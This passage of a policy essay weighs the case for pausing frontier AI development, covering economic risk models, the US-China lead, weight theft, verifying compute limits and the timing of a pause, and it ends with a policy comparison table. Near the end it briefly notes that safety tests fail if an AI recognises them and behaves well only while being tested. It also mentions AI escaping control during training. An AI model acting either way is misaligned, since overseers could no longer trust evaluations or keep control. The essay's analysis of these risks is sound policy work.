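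Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the same two dangers. He was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and he found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. A company's leaders could therefore want to launch earlier than humanity's long-term interests would justify, even if everyone agreed about the danger.

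### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In one version of his model, AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but brings a one-time, immediate risk of killing everyone. The highest acceptable risk depends mostly on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives.

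| Risk aversion | Acceptable risk for faster growth | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2, a year of an average American's life is worth 6 units on Jones's scale, and unlimited wealth could raise that only to 7, so people should take little risk to get richer. The gain from longer lives has no such ceiling, so a lower death rate matters far more in his model than faster economic growth.

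Jones also tries giving the future more weight. When AI brings unlimited wealth and halves the death rate, the acceptable risk then rises above 90 percent, because later generations live longer as well. He is comparing AI with no AI, so this doesn't contradict the case for patience. If AI came ten years late, almost all of those generations would still get their longer lives. Jones says it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to cover pauses and, after correcting an error in his code, found that pausing for a while is best in some cases.

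Spending money can also reduce risk, perhaps without slowing AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses the $10 million at which American agencies typically value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person. After allowing for the possibility that the spending might achieve little, he concludes that at least 1 percent of output a year is justified in most cases, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, 1 percent is about $290 billion a year.

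### What China would do

The United States could slow down alone for about as long as its lead over China. Pilz and colleagues found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI systems they studied, and China about 15 percent, though their data cover only some of the world's systems. The gap between the two countries' models is narrower than those shares suggest. Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

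A rival could close that gap overnight by stealing the model. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which a fast office internet connection can transfer in a little over two hours. The thief would still need chips to run it, and based on the 2025 shares, China could run only about a fifth as many copies as the United States. Better security therefore lets the leading country pause for longer without losing its lead.

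In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. He was objecting to the rivalry in the proposal, so his response is little evidence of whether China would accept a limit that bound both countries equally. In their discussion with Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may one day need a treaty.

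Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and governments to negotiate after that. If China insisted on racing, he would have developers resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

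Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes something similar for a single company. The company would stop work on capabilities, move those staff to safety and products, and start again if no rival followed. He warns that companies would have ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions, and that they rarely act on such evidence.

Smaller measures gain much less time. Lifland estimates from his modelling that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use each new model for research would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by three and a half to five months. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run will delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

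### Whether anyone could check a limit

Each country would want proof that the other had stopped. Bostrom suggests that inspectors could confirm that the biggest AI data centres are idle. Checking is fairly easy for the largest training runs. An H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days. They would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as a town, which is hard to hide. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only 290 chips to finish in the same time, and these would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

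Better algorithms make the inspectors' job harder over time. If the computation needed for a given result falls threefold a year, then in about four years a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take only 10²⁴, and inspectors will have to watch much smaller sites.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training at a conference in November. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). This objection is weak against a limit on today's largest training runs for a few years, but strong against a halt that has to last for decades, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

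Research is harder to monitor than training, because people can test many ideas on a few chips. Lifland favours a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. Inspectors would need to check what the chips are doing as well as count them, since a company can use the same chips to serve customers one hour and run experiments the next.

### Whether it is too early to pause

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, while Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. Their different estimates of the odds of an intelligence explosion explain only part of this disagreement.

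Suppose an explosion would bring a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and a year's pause now would remove a quarter of that risk. At a 15 percent chance of an explosion, the middle of Erdil's range, the pause lowers the overall risk by

0.15 × 20 × ¼ = 0.75 percentage points

which is exactly the break-even figure for people now alive. At 50 percent, which is still below Kokotajlo's odds, it lowers the risk by 2.5 points, more than three times what it costs. Erdil's odds alone therefore don't make a pause a bad bet. He would also need to think a catastrophe less likely than this, or expect more from a later pause. The two men do disagree about how well very powerful AI would treat people, and about how much it matters that today's models mostly seem nice.

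A later pause would probably achieve more, because researchers would have more capable models to study and the public would have seen more of what AI can do. Patel subtitled the discussion "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Bostrom adds that if people see an early pause achieve nothing, they may refuse a later one that would help.

Waiting for a better moment to slow down works only if that moment comes before AI takes over AI research. If AI does so in 2027, as Kokotajlo expects, a government that waits for clearer evidence may have only a few months left to act by the time the evidence arrives.

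The signers of the July letter asked for preparation of the means to slow down before anyone decides to use them, and Erdil and Kokotajlo could both support that. Inspectors need training, countries have to agree on what counts as a large training run, and companies have to secure their models. None of this can be done in the weeks after a warning. At $10 million a life, an American programme costing $34 billion would be worth its price if it lowered the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point.

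Governments could also agree in advance on what evidence would make them act. Bostrom models this with safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of catastrophe. A system with a 95 percent risk passes three such tests in a row about once in 8,000 attempts. One with a 20 percent risk passes all three about half the time, so the tests catch terrible systems much better than moderately dangerous ones. They would catch neither kind if the AI recognised the tests and behaved well only while taking them.

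Preparing for a pause also has dangers. Bostrom warns that a control system strong enough to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism, and a government might use it for reasons unrelated to safety. Preparation is also no substitute for a pause if Kokotajlo's forecast is right, because a two-year programme that starts now would end in late 2028, which would be too late.

The table compares the main policies if human-level AI arrives early, within about three years, or late, after twenty years or more.

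| Policy | Early arrival | Late arrival | Holds up under both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop AI as fast as possible | Leaves the least time to fix alignment and security | Brings benefits sooner, with time to correct mistakes | No, only late |
| Pause frontier research now | Buys time when it is most valuable, if China joins or the pause is short | Delays benefits and may use up public support too soon | No, only early |
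| Race to the capability, then pause before deployment | Fails if AI escapes control during training | Leaves time to develop good tests first | Mainly late |
| Let the ceiling on training compute rise gradually | Slows development, if governments can agree in time | Costs little if the ceiling stays well above what developers need | Partly |
| Require a wait before new models do AI research | Gains a few months | Costs little | Yes, but the gain is small |
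| Protect model weights and research secrets | Preserves the lead that a pause would use up | Still prevents theft and misuse | Yes |
| Prepare inspections and agree on when to act | May not be ready in time | Ready long before anyone needs it | Yes, if work starts now |
| Spend more on safety research and defences | Helps where results come quickly | Leaves time for slow projects to finish | Yes |
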